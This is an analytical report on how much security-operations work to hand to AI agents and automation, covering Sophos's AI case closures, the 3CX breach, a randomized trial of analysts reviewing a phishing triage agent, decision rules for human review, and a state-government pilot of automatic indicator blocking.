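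That last step is hard to reconcile with AI closing 52% of cases alone over a period that included February. The most likely explanation is that the triage agent rated most of those cases too minor for an analyst. If so, the figure mainly measures how often AI classifies a case as needing no action.

Sophos disclosed no error rate for any of this. Montenegro, whose employer does business with many technology companies, asks how often the containment actions hit harmless activity. If most of the closures are dismissals, though, the number of real attacks among them matters more. Munshaw reports that Kyle Falkenhagen, Sophos' head of product management, advises buyers to ask every vendor what happens when its AI is wrong, and to move on if the vendor can't explain. Buyers could reasonably ask Sophos for its false dismissal rate.

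### When a Sophos analyst decides

Sophos has two operating modes. For frequent, well-bounded work, it uses what it calls "human-on-the-loop", where AI acts first within limits that analysts keep adjusting. When the stakes are high, the attack is unfamiliar or the decision depends on the customer's business, it uses what it calls "human-in-the-loop", where an analyst decides before anything happens.

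The second mode is prior approval. The first counts as later review only if someone goes back to the cases, since an analyst can adjust an agent's limits after looking at monthly totals, without opening any cases. Sophos hasn't published how many closed cases its analysts reopen.

The service terms suggest that people do handle the serious cases. Sophos promises customers of the more expensive tier that it will respond to 90% of high-severity and critical investigations within 60 minutes, a much looser standard than 89 seconds. The 60 minutes begin when Sophos "personnel" classify the case as high-severity or critical.

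Falkenhagen gives a good reason for involving people. In Munshaw's article, he says that AI "doesn't know your business" and that shutting down a compromised server at the wrong time could be technically correct and still devastate revenue. An analyst at Sophos may not know the customer's business either, but the customer does, and Sophos lets each customer choose whether to be asked.

### Notify, Collaborate and Authorize

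The customer picks a threat response mode when it joins the service. This choice is separate from how Sophos internally divides work between AI and analysts.

| Mode | What Sophos may do without asking | If nobody at the customer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Only | Investigate and send advice | The threat remains until the customer acts |
| Collaborate | Investigate, query machines and collect evidence | Sophos waits |
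| Collaborate, with the no-answer option | The same at first | Sophos acts as it would under Authorize |
| Authorize | Contain the threat and report afterwards | Sophos has already acted |

Sophos advises against using Notify Only for long, because the company cannot resolve threats for customers who use it. Collaborate suits a customer that wants to make its own decisions but may not be able to do the work. Sophos gives the example of an IT manager on holiday without a laptop during a ransomware attack. The manager can give permission and leave the rest to Sophos.

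The no-answer option applies when the manager doesn't pick up, but Sophos must first make reasonable attempts to reach every contact on the customer's list. The terms set no fixed waiting time, though Sophos asks customers to try to respond within 60 minutes in serious cases. Sophos doesn't phone about medium-severity cases, so the option probably matters mostly for serious ones.

With this option, a customer has a say during the day but may lose it at night, when its staff are asleep. An out-of-date phone number can have the same effect, and Sophos makes customers responsible for keeping their contact details current.

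The contract also gives customers a reason to choose Authorize. If a customer refuses a change, such as isolating a server, and the attack gets worse, Sophos accepts no liability for the damage. Customers also acknowledge that changes they authorize could interrupt their systems.

Sophos doesn't appear to have published the share of customers using each mode. Joe Levy, its chief technology officer at the time, described Authorize in CRN's *Sophos CTO Joe Levy On Surging MDR Demand And Endpoint Security Updates* as customers handing over the keys, but gave no numbers. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether AI contains few attacks because Sophos limits it or because customers do. The mode matters much less for closing harmless cases, which need no response, so even a Notify Only customer has nothing to approve.

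Under Authorize, Sophos doesn't need the customer's approval to act, but a person at Sophos may still make the decision. When Sophos introduced its Microsoft 365 actions in spring 2025, it said its analysts would carry them out, immediately under Authorize and after the customer consented under Collaborate. In one published example, Sophos automatically created a case and assigned it to an analyst, who investigated and then disabled the employee's sign-in. In the August case, software disabled a sign-in by itself. Customers who want to know whether a person will judge a case have to ask about automation as well as the response mode.

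### The 3CX attack

The 2023 attack on 3CX is a good test of how safe it is to close alerts automatically. Closing an alert seems like one of the safest actions to automate because it doesn't stop anything from working. 3CX makes phone software for businesses and said that more than 600,000 companies used it. Attackers linked to North Korea got into its systems and hid malicious code in its desktop app, which 3CX then signed and sent to customers as an ordinary update.

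From March 22, customers reported on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne, an EDR product, was flagging the 3CX app, and many wondered whether this was a false positive. 3CX checked the app with VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and none flagged it. 3CX took no further action until March 29, when the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported an attack. The next day 3CX told customers to uninstall the app.

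The mistake was understandable, because the app came from its real maker through the usual channel with a valid signature, and security tools do sometimes flag harmless updates. Enrichment would have made things worse, because the facts it normally adds, such as the publisher's name and the file's reputation, all suggested that the app was safe. An AI agent with the same facts could easily have reached the same verdict in 89 seconds. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. However, people misjudged the 3CX alerts, so the case isn't evidence that AI makes this mistake more often than people do.

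Automation could still spread the mistake further. When administrators at different companies review the same alert, some of them will investigate it. If one provider's agent handles that alert for thousands of customers, it may give all of them the same wrong answer. Sophos may also use the outcome of an investigation to filter out similar activity later, and its terms don't require it to review what it has filtered. A wrong verdict could then prevent later alerts from becoming cases.

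One advantage of a large provider is that it can see the same alert appear at hundreds of customers on the same morning. A poisoned update and a faulty detection rule both produce this pattern, so it is a reason for a person to investigate which one happened.

The 3CX alerts also show that the harm from wrongly dismissing an alert can vary widely. On most of the infected computers, the attackers seem to have done little beyond collecting information. The security company Kaspersky found, on fewer than ten computers, a more capable backdoor that gave the attackers control of the machine, and the attackers seemed particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. Almost everyone who ignored the alert avoided serious consequences, which makes the next alert easier to ignore.

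### Why false dismissals last longer

A wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrongly isolated computer, because someone soon complains about the isolation, while an intruder tries to stay hidden. The 3CX attack was discovered within a week, largely because several security companies could see the same malicious app at many customers. When an intruder uses a stolen password to break into one small company, there is no matching evidence at other companies, so a wrongly closed alert could go unnoticed for months.

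Sophos's triage agent treats penetration tests as benign and filters out their alerts, which saves analysts a lot of unnecessary work. But a good test uses the same methods as a real intruder, and Levy told CRN that it is "very difficult to distinguish" the two. If the agent mistakes an intruder for a tester, it could filter out the alerts when the attack is most active.

Sophos might find such mistakes later. Its threat hunters look for attackers who have evaded controls, and they open a new case when they find one. When it confirms an attack, Sophos could also check whether it had earlier closed a related alert. Both methods would miss errors involving attacks that nobody ever noticed, so the resulting count would be a minimum.

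### Estimating the error by sampling

Analysts can estimate the rest by reopening a random sample of the cases that AI closed and investigating them from the beginning. They should not see the AI's verdict while they investigate, because it could sway them.

Suppose AI closes 10,400 cases in a month and analysts reopen 300. If three of those turn out to be real attacks, the estimated false dismissal rate is 1%, which implies about 104 missed attacks that month. Because the estimate is based on only three attacks, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 300.

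Finding no attacks in a sample of 300 closed cases would give reasonable confidence that attacks make up less than about 1% of all closed cases, but it would not prove that there were none. If q is the share of closed cases that are real attacks, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones is about (1 − q)^300, which is still 5% when q is 1%. For a sample of n cases with no attacks, the upper limit on q is about 3/n.

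Whether 1% is good enough depends on what a missed attack costs. The earlier calculation showed that closing a case without review makes sense only if pF is less than R, where p is the chance that the case is a real attack, F is the loss from dismissing a real attack and R is the cost of a review. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from ransomware at $1.53 million. If one in 20 missed attacks ended in ransomware and the others cost nothing, F would average $76,500. If a review cost $50, closing cases unreviewed would then be worthwhile only if fewer than one in 1,530 were a real attack, so a rate of 1% would be about 15 times too high.

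To show that the rate is below one in 1,530, analysts would need to reopen about 4,600 cases and find no attacks in any of them. No customer could do this, because at four AI-closed cases a year it would take more than a thousand years to accumulate enough cases. Sophos could, since it said in the webinar that it had 500 analysts. Each would need to review about nine cases, perhaps over several months. This is a manageable amount of checking compared with the thousands of blocks a day at NCSA.

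Sophos could make the sample more useful by reviewing every closed case that involves an administrator's account or an essential server, and only a small random share of the rest. It would then have a full count of wrongly closed cases where a missed attack would do the most harm. It should also sample cases that analysts closed, because people dismiss real attacks too. If AI wrongly closes one case in 1,000 and analysts wrongly close one in 500 of the same type, sending every case back to analysts would make the service slower and less safe.

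The reviewers will miss some attacks too. If they recognize only 80% of the real ones, finding three in 300 cases would suggest a rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. Random sampling is of little use for the tens of millions of detections that never become cases, because attacks among them are so rare that even a sample of thousands would probably contain none. For those detections, it is better to stage attacks and count how many the software discards. Since the triage agent filters out penetration tests, the staged attacks would have to be unrecognizable to it as tests.

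## How much a human reviewer catches: experiments with analysts

Prior approval prevents harm only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong, and reviewers may not. In a Russian-language article from October 2026, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) reports that analysts who were told by an AI that activity was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts without its advice.

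The figure almost certainly comes from a randomized trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which classifies emails that employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly labeled harmless. Analysts working without the agent missed 17% of such emails, so the ratio is about 2.7.

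### The phishing trial

Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each had to classify 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the message text, lists of links, and attachments that were safe to open. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious.

A control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. An "Aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged first. A "Blind" group of 59 got the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and didn't know AI had sorted the queue.

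The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono invented its mistakes. To create a false dismissal, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and swapped in a plausible explanation of why it was harmless. Each queue contained one false dismissal and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Analysts who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy, and recognizing a malicious email counted four times as much as recognizing a harmless one.

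| Agent's verdict | Analysts' answer | With the verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Each analyst saw only one false dismissal, so the widely cited ratio compares about 26 of 56 analysts with about 9 of 52. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 5.

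Antipov's wording also makes the result seem broader than it is. Each queue contained five malicious emails, and the agent was right about four. In the table, analysts with the agent missed an average of 0.94 malicious emails and analysts without it missed 0.89, which is practically the same. Analysts with the agent missed the email it had dismissed more often, missed the other four slightly less often, and raised far fewer false alarms.

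Some of the extra misses may have come from the order of the queue. In the Aware group, the false dismissal was among 19 harmless emails late in the queue, when analysts may have stopped expecting attacks. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its errors could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono compares errors only between the Aware and control groups.

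Antipov wants tighter limits on letting AI finish an investigation, while Bono argues that the agent should close the emails it classifies as harmless, as Microsoft's product already does. Bono's reasons are that analysts mostly agree with the agent about those emails and that reviewing them achieves little.

Based on the trial's results, an agent as accurate as the one tested would flag 80 of every 100 malicious emails, and analysts would confirm about 70 of those. If they also reviewed the 20 it dismissed, they would catch about 11 more. With the trial's share of malicious emails, analysts would have to review about 37 dismissed emails to find each extra attack. Bono labels the review times as seconds, but they match the totals for a queue only if they are minutes. Each extra attack would then take a little over an hour to find, or closer to two hours with the 12% share of malicious emails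 that Bono found in live operation. That could be a very good use of time for an email that the attacker also sent to the finance department, but a poor one for a clumsy scam that the recipient has already reported.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag. In a security operations center, the first error could lead an analyst to approve isolating a healthy server, and the second could lead them to overlook an intruder.

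Bono's trial tested for automation bias with both verdicts but found clear evidence of it only when the agent called an email harmless. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts were not significantly more likely to make that mistake than the control group, which worked without the agent. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, so they weren't just accepting the verdict without checking. The payment scheme may have contributed, because it rewarded people for looking hard for attacks.

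Even experienced reviewers can be misled by a wrong automated suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

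The effect of incorrect advice can also be much smaller. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may be why they so rarely followed incorrect advice. By contrast, an analyst who opens an approval request usually sees the software's conclusion first.

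The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A form that requires one click to approve an isolation but a written justification to refuse it encourages approval.

AI advice can still improve people's accuracy on average. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people without security expertise and found that a language model helped them raise fewer false alarms about phishing and miss fewer network intrusions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without Dropzone AI's product in simulated investigations, and Dropzone AI puts the gain in accuracy at 22–29%. But an average over all cases can hide how people perform in the few where the AI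 is wrong, which are the only cases where an approver can prevent a mistake.

### Asking for explanations, not verdicts

Analysts who can choose how to use AI don't seem eager to let it make their decisions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the MDR company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. About half asked for an explanation, such as what something did or meant. By task, 31% of the questions were about commands that analysts had found on a computer or wanted to write, and 22% were requests to write or edit text.

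The analysts had a good reason not to ask for verdicts, though. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Without that evidence, it could explain a command much better than it could judge whether an administrator had a legitimate reason to run it. In Bono's trial, verdicts appeared on the screen unrequested, and such verdicts may sway even an analyst who rarely asks for one. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were accurate or led to better decisions.

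A newer field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an AI "companion". It could look up evidence itself by searching logs, checking addresses and identifying a device's owner. It also drafted a report, but it couldn't change anything on the university's systems. Other analysts used it voluntarily during the last four months and reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports.

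A reuse rate that high could mean that the companion was nearly always right or that analysts were careless, so it doesn't show how many errors they would catch. Banstola and colleagues found that reuse depended heavily on how easily analysts could check the companion's work. The companion presented evidence in the format that analysts already used, and a later version added a screenshot of every lookup. Analysts could then compare a claim with its source in seconds, without repeating the search.

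### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means approving requests by habit because there are so many. It builds up with repetition, whereas automation bias can affect even the first request of the day. None of these studies measured approval fatigue. Bono's analysts handled 25 emails in about 50 minutes, and the analysts at eSentire and the university used AI only when they wanted to, whereas an approver on a night shift can't choose when to use it.

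The workload makes fatigue plausible. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day. At two minutes each, roughly the pace in Bono's trial, reviewing them all would take 100 hours. If one alert in ten led to an approval request, reviewing the requests would still take ten hours a day.

Fatigue from approving harmless actions would also make analysts review risky ones less carefully. Suppose a team requires approval for 300 harmless lookups a day as well as for isolating servers. Besides taking time, approving the lookups would get analysts used to saying yes. Dropping approval for the lookups could therefore make the server approvals more reliable. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require following analysts for weeks and checking whether they catch fewer errors as requests pile up.

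### A rule for imperfect reviewers

The earlier rule for acting without review assumed a perfect reviewer. As before, p is the chance that the attack is real, C is the loss from acting on harmless activity, and D is the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. Let r be the fraction of wrongful actions that the reviewer stops.

Acting at once still has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Waiting for review costs D if the attack is real. If it isn't, the reviewer lets the action through anyway with probability 1 − r, so the expected loss from waiting is pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)C. Acting at once is better when

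(1 − p)C < pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)C, which simplifies to p > rC/(rC + D).

With r = 1, this is the original rule. In the invented payment server example, C is $200,000 and D is $300,000, so the threshold is 40% with a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer stops only 30% of wrongful isolations, rC is $60,000 and the threshold falls to 60,000/360,000, or about 17%.

If the chance of a real attack is 25%, which lies between those thresholds, isolating the server at once has an expected loss of $150,000. Waiting for the weak reviewer has an expected loss of $180,000, so removing the review saves $30,000. But if better tools or training raised r to 0.8, the expected loss from waiting would fall to $105,000, $45,000 less than from acting at once. A weak reviewer can therefore be as much a reason to improve the review as to remove it. In this example, review is worth keeping if the reviewer can stop more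 than half of the wrongful isolations.

Bono's trial gives a rough value for r. Analysts with the agent rejected 46% of its wrong "malicious" verdicts, which would put the server's threshold at about 23%. The control group correctly cleared 52% of the same type of email, so automation bias explains little of the low rejection rate. Many of the analysts found these emails hard to judge or preferred to be cautious. But the trial used only five such emails, and its analysts risked only a few points. They might think harder before isolating a real server that a business's payments depend on.

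*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, gives a higher estimate of analysts' performance. Citing unspecified operational data, it estimates that experienced analysts typically reject 70–80% of false alarms and detect 85–90% of real attacks. At r = 0.75, the server's threshold would be about 33%.

An analyst who rejects 75% of ordinary false alarms may catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes, however, because both may struggle with the same cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for one system that makes errors and another that checks for them. If b is the chance of an error in a given case and t is the chance that the checker misses it, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

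E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The first term is the average error rate times the average miss rate. The second is the covariance of the two rates, which is positive when errors are more likely in the cases where the checker is more likely to miss them.

For example, suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The software errs in 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, and the reviewer would miss 10% of errors in easy cases and 70% in hard ones. Averaged over the two kinds of case, the software's error rate is 10% and the reviewer's miss rate is 40%. If the two rates were independent, errors would get through in 4% of cases. Instead, they get through in 6.4%, because most of the software's errors are in hard cases, where the reviewer misses more. The reviewer therefore stops 36% of the software's errors, compared with the 60% that the average miss rate implies. Ghanem adds that a person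 who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which could lower r further.

Reviewers can also refuse to contain a real attack. In Bono's trial, analysts using the agent rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts. If m is the share of real attacks that the reviewer refuses to contain and L is the further loss from each refusal, the threshold becomes rC/(rC + D + mL). For the server, with r = 0.46, m = 0.12 and an invented L of $1 million, the threshold falls from about 23% to 18%. A team that counts only the bad isolations its reviewers prevent will overestimate the benefit of review.

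### Making review better

One way to reduce over-reliance, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, is to have analysts decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for investigating alerts, warns that such methods may lead people to rely on AI too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust it. The tool instead shows evidence for and against each explanation without recommending one.

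Both approaches take time because the analyst has to do more of the thinking. That increases D, so they make more sense for a payment server than for a laptop. Making evidence easier to check, as the university's companion did with its screenshots, could improve review without slowing it down.

A team can measure r by mixing deliberately wrong requests into the queue, as Bono did. The software must not carry out these requests even if someone approves them, and the mistakes should resemble its real ones. If analysts stop 46 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 36% and 56%. Repeating the test at the end of a busy week would give some indication of the effect of fatigue.

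### Responsibility and business knowledge

Approval may be worthwhile even if r is low, because it also makes someone responsible. Ghanem argues that people must remain accountable because current governance rules don't let them delegate accountability to a machine, and that they need the authority to halt the system as a last resort. A named approver can explain a decision to the staff it affected and has a personal reason to ask questions before agreeing.

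This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to approve every action. A manager who signs a standing authorization can be responsible for whatever the software does under it. Making an overworked analyst approve hundreds of requests could weaken accountability, because the analyst would be blamed for mistakes that nobody in that position could reliably catch.

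The argument from business knowledge favors prior approval more directly. Antipov gives the example of a new service appearing on ten servers at once. It could be an attack or a planned installation, and the software can distinguish the two only if it finds a matching change request. If the company's administrators install things first and file the request later, that request won't exist yet, but a colleague who knows about the installation can settle the question in one phone call.

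Bono's trial couldn't measure this advantage because its analysts were outsiders judging another company's mail. Someone at Microsoft might have recognized a supplier's name or known that a strange request was genuine, so r could be higher when reviewers know the organization. But this requires the approver to have that knowledge, and for a payment server, whoever runs the payment system is more likely to have it than the analyst on shift.

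## Blocking traffic automatically: a pilot in US state governments

Organizations can consult the person who runs the payment system when requests are rare, but blocking traffic involves far too many decisions to ask someone about each one. For decades, organizations have let software make most of them. Spam filters reject mail, intrusion prevention systems drop connections that match known attacks, and web firewalls refuse suspicious requests, all before anyone reviews them. Yet many organizations require an analyst's approval before their own software can block an address at the firewall.

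Both practices can make sense, because "blocking" covers actions that differ greatly in how much they block. A mistaken block by a spam filter usually loses one message, and one by a web firewall refuses one request. A firewall rule against an address cuts the whole organization off from everything hosted there until the rule expires or somebody removes it.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) points out that organizations that review their own blocks often let antivirus vendors take the same actions without knowing how the vendor decides. The laboratory attributes this partly to a local balance of risk and reward that favors letting the vendor decide. Presumably, analysts have to answer for their own rule if it cuts off the tax office, but not for a vendor's mistake.

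### How the pilot worked

In 2019, the US cybersecurity agency CISA funded the laboratory to test automatic blocking in live government networks. CISA's *State, Local, Tribal & Territorial Cyber Information Sharing Program* lists the participants as Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas, Maricopa County in Arizona, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which passes threat information between state and local governments. The laboratory announced the one-year pilot in July 2020 and its results that December. StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states’ response times to minutes* reports that 16 states, cities and large counties were taking part by then.

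The pilot dealt with indicators of compromise, which are traces linked to an attack, such as an internet address, a domain (a website's name) or a file's hash (a short code computed from its contents). Organizations can subscribe to long lists of indicators, but many security teams don't use them routinely. Watson (2021), in *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense*, blames the volume of the lists and their lack of context. Watson argues that an indicator is most useful while attackers are reusing it against several organizations and security vendors haven't yet blocked it. That period can be short, so a team that takes three days to prove an address malicious may finish after the attacker has abandoned it.

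In the pilot, software collected alerts and reports from several sources and extracted possible indicators. It scored each one and sent the results to participants in a standard format that their SOAR tools could read. A participant's software could then block the indicator or pass it to an analyst. An indicator that passed the automatic test started with a score of 2, which rose to 3 once an analyst vetted it and to 4 once an analyst validated it. Johns Hopkins APL's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020) offers several versions of many of the procedures, so governments with different tolerances for risk can choose how much to automate.

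### The low-regret test

The laboratory used what it calls a low-regret test to choose which indicators to block without review. The team asked how much legitimate activity would stop if the block were a mistake. If almost none would, the software could block without waiting for proof of an attack. Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020) quotes Watson's summary: "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry." In the earlier decision rule, these are the cases where C is close to zero.

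The rules were simple enough for software to apply within seconds. Under the methodology Johns Hopkins APL published, any suspicious domain registered less than 30 days earlier counted as low-regret. For an internet address, the software first checked a list of protected addresses. Unless the alert came from a highly trusted source, the address also had to be on an existing blocklist and have no more than two associated domains.

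The participants could add their own check. In *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, Frick (2021), who led the pilot, recommends searching the organization's records to see whether any user or tool has ever contacted the address, website or file. The table applies both sets of rules to three targets.

| Target | Result | What a mistaken block would stop |
|---|---|---|
| A domain registered last week that nobody in the organization has visited | Software blocks it | Usually nothing |
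| An address shared by thousands of cloud customers | An analyst decides, because it has more than two domains | Every service at that address, including any the organization uses |
| The payroll provider | An analyst decides, because staff use it regularly | Payroll, possibly just before payday |

Sharing centers and individual governments have different information for these checks. The laboratory found that software using the shared rules could classify about a third of incoming threat intelligence as low-regret. Frick reports that up to 99% of indicators, after removing false positives, had no record of use in the organization. The figures are compatible because MS-ISAC can see that a domain is new but can't see every website that Louisiana's staff visit. A government's own check can therefore approve blocking an old domain if none of its staff use it.

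But the fact that nobody has visited a site is weak evidence that nobody will need it tomorrow. Suppose the payroll provider moves its sign-in page to a domain it registered last week. The new domain would pass the age test and the local check, and it probably wouldn't be on a protected list yet. If a security tool wrongly flagged it, the software would block it, and staff would discover the problem when they tried to file their hours. The software could also block a new emergency-relief website, which is a particular concern for a state government.

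The two-domain limit has a different weakness. It catches addresses that host many websites, but not addresses that many people share for browsing. Mobile phone companies often put large numbers of customers behind one address, which may host no websites. If one infected phone got that address onto a blocklist, the address would fall within the limit, and blocking incoming traffic from it could keep hundreds of residents off a state's benefits website.

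The pilot also confused whether an indicator is malicious with whether blocking it would cause regret. The laboratory states that the first has no bearing on the second, but its software could mark an address low-regret because a trusted source had flagged it. Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, also recommends marking indicators low-regret when analysts are confident they are malicious. A hacked payroll provider would be malicious, but blocking it would still stop payroll. The 2018 paper handles that case better by putting compromised but essential websites in a high-benefit, high-regret class where people should oversee the response.

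### Three days, eight hours and three minutes

According to figures that StateScoop obtained from the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, blocking an indicator by hand could often take as long as three days from the first detection. Automation reduced that to about eight hours when a person had to approve each block, and to about three minutes when no approval was required.

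Most of the time saved came from automating the work around the decision, which cut the total from three days to eight hours. Removing the approval saved almost eight more hours. Checking an address takes far less than eight hours, so most of that time was probably spent waiting. Frick notes that analysts normally handle indicators when their other duties allow. A government with someone available around the clock to approve blocks might get much of the benefit while keeping the review.

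Three days may not have been the average response time before the pilot. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* describes it as the average, but StateScoop's wording suggests it was closer to the slow end. The critical infrastructure companies in the laboratory's earlier work had less time to save than a government that takes three days. Their response time fell from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and some preapproved responses took one second, according to IACD (2020), the site for the laboratory's automated defense framework.

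Speed mattered for at least one participant. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state blocked 270,000 attacks from one source on the day that source was first observed, and half a million over several days. If the first day's attacks had been spread evenly over 24 hours, an eight-hour wait for approval would have let through about 90,000 of them.

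The laboratory didn't define an attack, and the figure may count every attempted connection, so it doesn't show that the state avoided 90,000 break-ins. One program making just over three attempts a second would produce 270,000 in a day, and most or all of them might have failed anyway. A count of infected computers with and without the feed would have been more useful.

The laboratory doesn't seem to have published how many blocks were wrong. In its announcement, it promises "near certainty" that a block will not disrupt operations, but this is the rule's goal, not a measured result. Frick reports that reviewing the automatic blocks and fixing any problems took the organizations less analyst time than reviewing each indicator beforehand. This suggests that problems were manageable, though Frick doesn't give the number of hours or errors.

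Reviewing blocks afterward could be efficient because most of them probably never stop anything. Suppose software blocks 5,000 domains in a month and computers inside the organization try to reach 40 of them. Analysts can ignore the other 4,960, because even a mistaken block does no harm if nobody tries to reach the domain. Each of the 40 is worth checking, since it could involve an infected computer, an employee who clicked on a bad link or a legitimate website blocked by mistake. This method works less well for incoming traffic, where the software may block a resident who gives up without telling anyone.

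This also means that the safest blocks often bring little benefit. The 2018 paper classifies blocking a suspicious address that nobody has ever contacted as both low-regret and low-benefit. It still recommends automating such blocks, because each one has almost no downside and a few will stop a real attack.

MS-ISAC opened the feed to its members after the pilot. The Center for Internet Security's *Real-Time Indicator Feeds* describes a current service that draws on more than 200 sources. It lists automatic firewall blocking, investigation and searching for past attacks as uses, but doesn't give the share of members that block automatically. Kizzee writes in *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* that federal funding for state and local cybersecurity has ended, so states and localities now have to sustain such work themselves.

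### Detecting without blocking

An organization can also use an indicator or attack pattern without blocking anything. An intrusion detection system typically examines a copy of the traffic and raises an alert, while an intrusion prevention system sits in the traffic's path and can drop a connection. Many web firewalls likewise have one mode that logs the requests each rule would have blocked and another that blocks them.

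Teams often run a new rule in detect-only mode first so they can find its mistakes before it blocks customers. Suppose the rule matches 200 requests to an online shop in a day. If the log shows that 150 came from customers with an apostrophe in their surname, the shop can correct the rule before turning on blocking. But detect-only mode doesn't stop any requests, so if the other 50 were attacks, they reached the website.

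Staying in detect-only mode for long also creates work, because each match to an indicator of compromise becomes an alert that someone has to judge. In SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), 37% of respondents said these alerts take the longest of any type to triage and investigate. A team that leaves blocking off because it fears mistakes may not have time to read the alerts either, in which case the attack continues.

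The best mode depends on what the rule matches. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes logging, active monitoring and blocking as choices a defender can make for each indicator. A file hash identifies one exact file, so it almost never matches anything else by accident. Internet addresses are less precise, because cloud companies reassign them from one customer to another, and attackers sometimes use hacked servers that are still doing legitimate work.

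A precise match can still be the wrong thing to block. Paine et al. give the example of a common remote administration tool, which both attackers and many help desks use. A hash identifies the tool equally well in both cases. They suggest considering who is using it and when. Support staff using it during working hours may be routine, while an accountant's computer running it at 3 a.m. would be suspicious.

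There doesn't seem to be a good recent count of how many organizations turn on blocking in intrusion prevention systems or web firewalls. A single percentage would be hard to interpret, because organizations can turn blocking on for individual rules. An organization that lets its 50 most reliable rules block traffic and has 500 others only log it would count as having turned blocking on, even though most of its rules block nothing.

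### Removing mail that has already arrived

Removing a delivered message is more noticeable than rejecting it on arrival, because the recipient may have read it or started acting on it. Microsoft nevertheless does this automatically. According to Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge*, the feature uses newly updated spam and malware signatures to find messages delivered in the previous 48 hours. It moves those with malware attachments to quarantine, whether or not anyone has read them, without notifying users.

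For years Microsoft treated the results of its automated email investigations more cautiously. These investigations start from something malicious, such as a file or link, and group related messages. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's guidance, the software took no remediation action without approval from the customer's security team.

In 2025 Microsoft let customers replace that approval with automatic removal. Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* describes separate settings for messages that share a malicious file and those that share a malicious link. In December 2025, Microsoft extended the option to clusters of similar messages (Microsoft, 2025), a looser criterion because messages can resemble each other without sharing anything harmful. HandsOnTek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, which reposts Microsoft's notice, says the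 extension is off by default.

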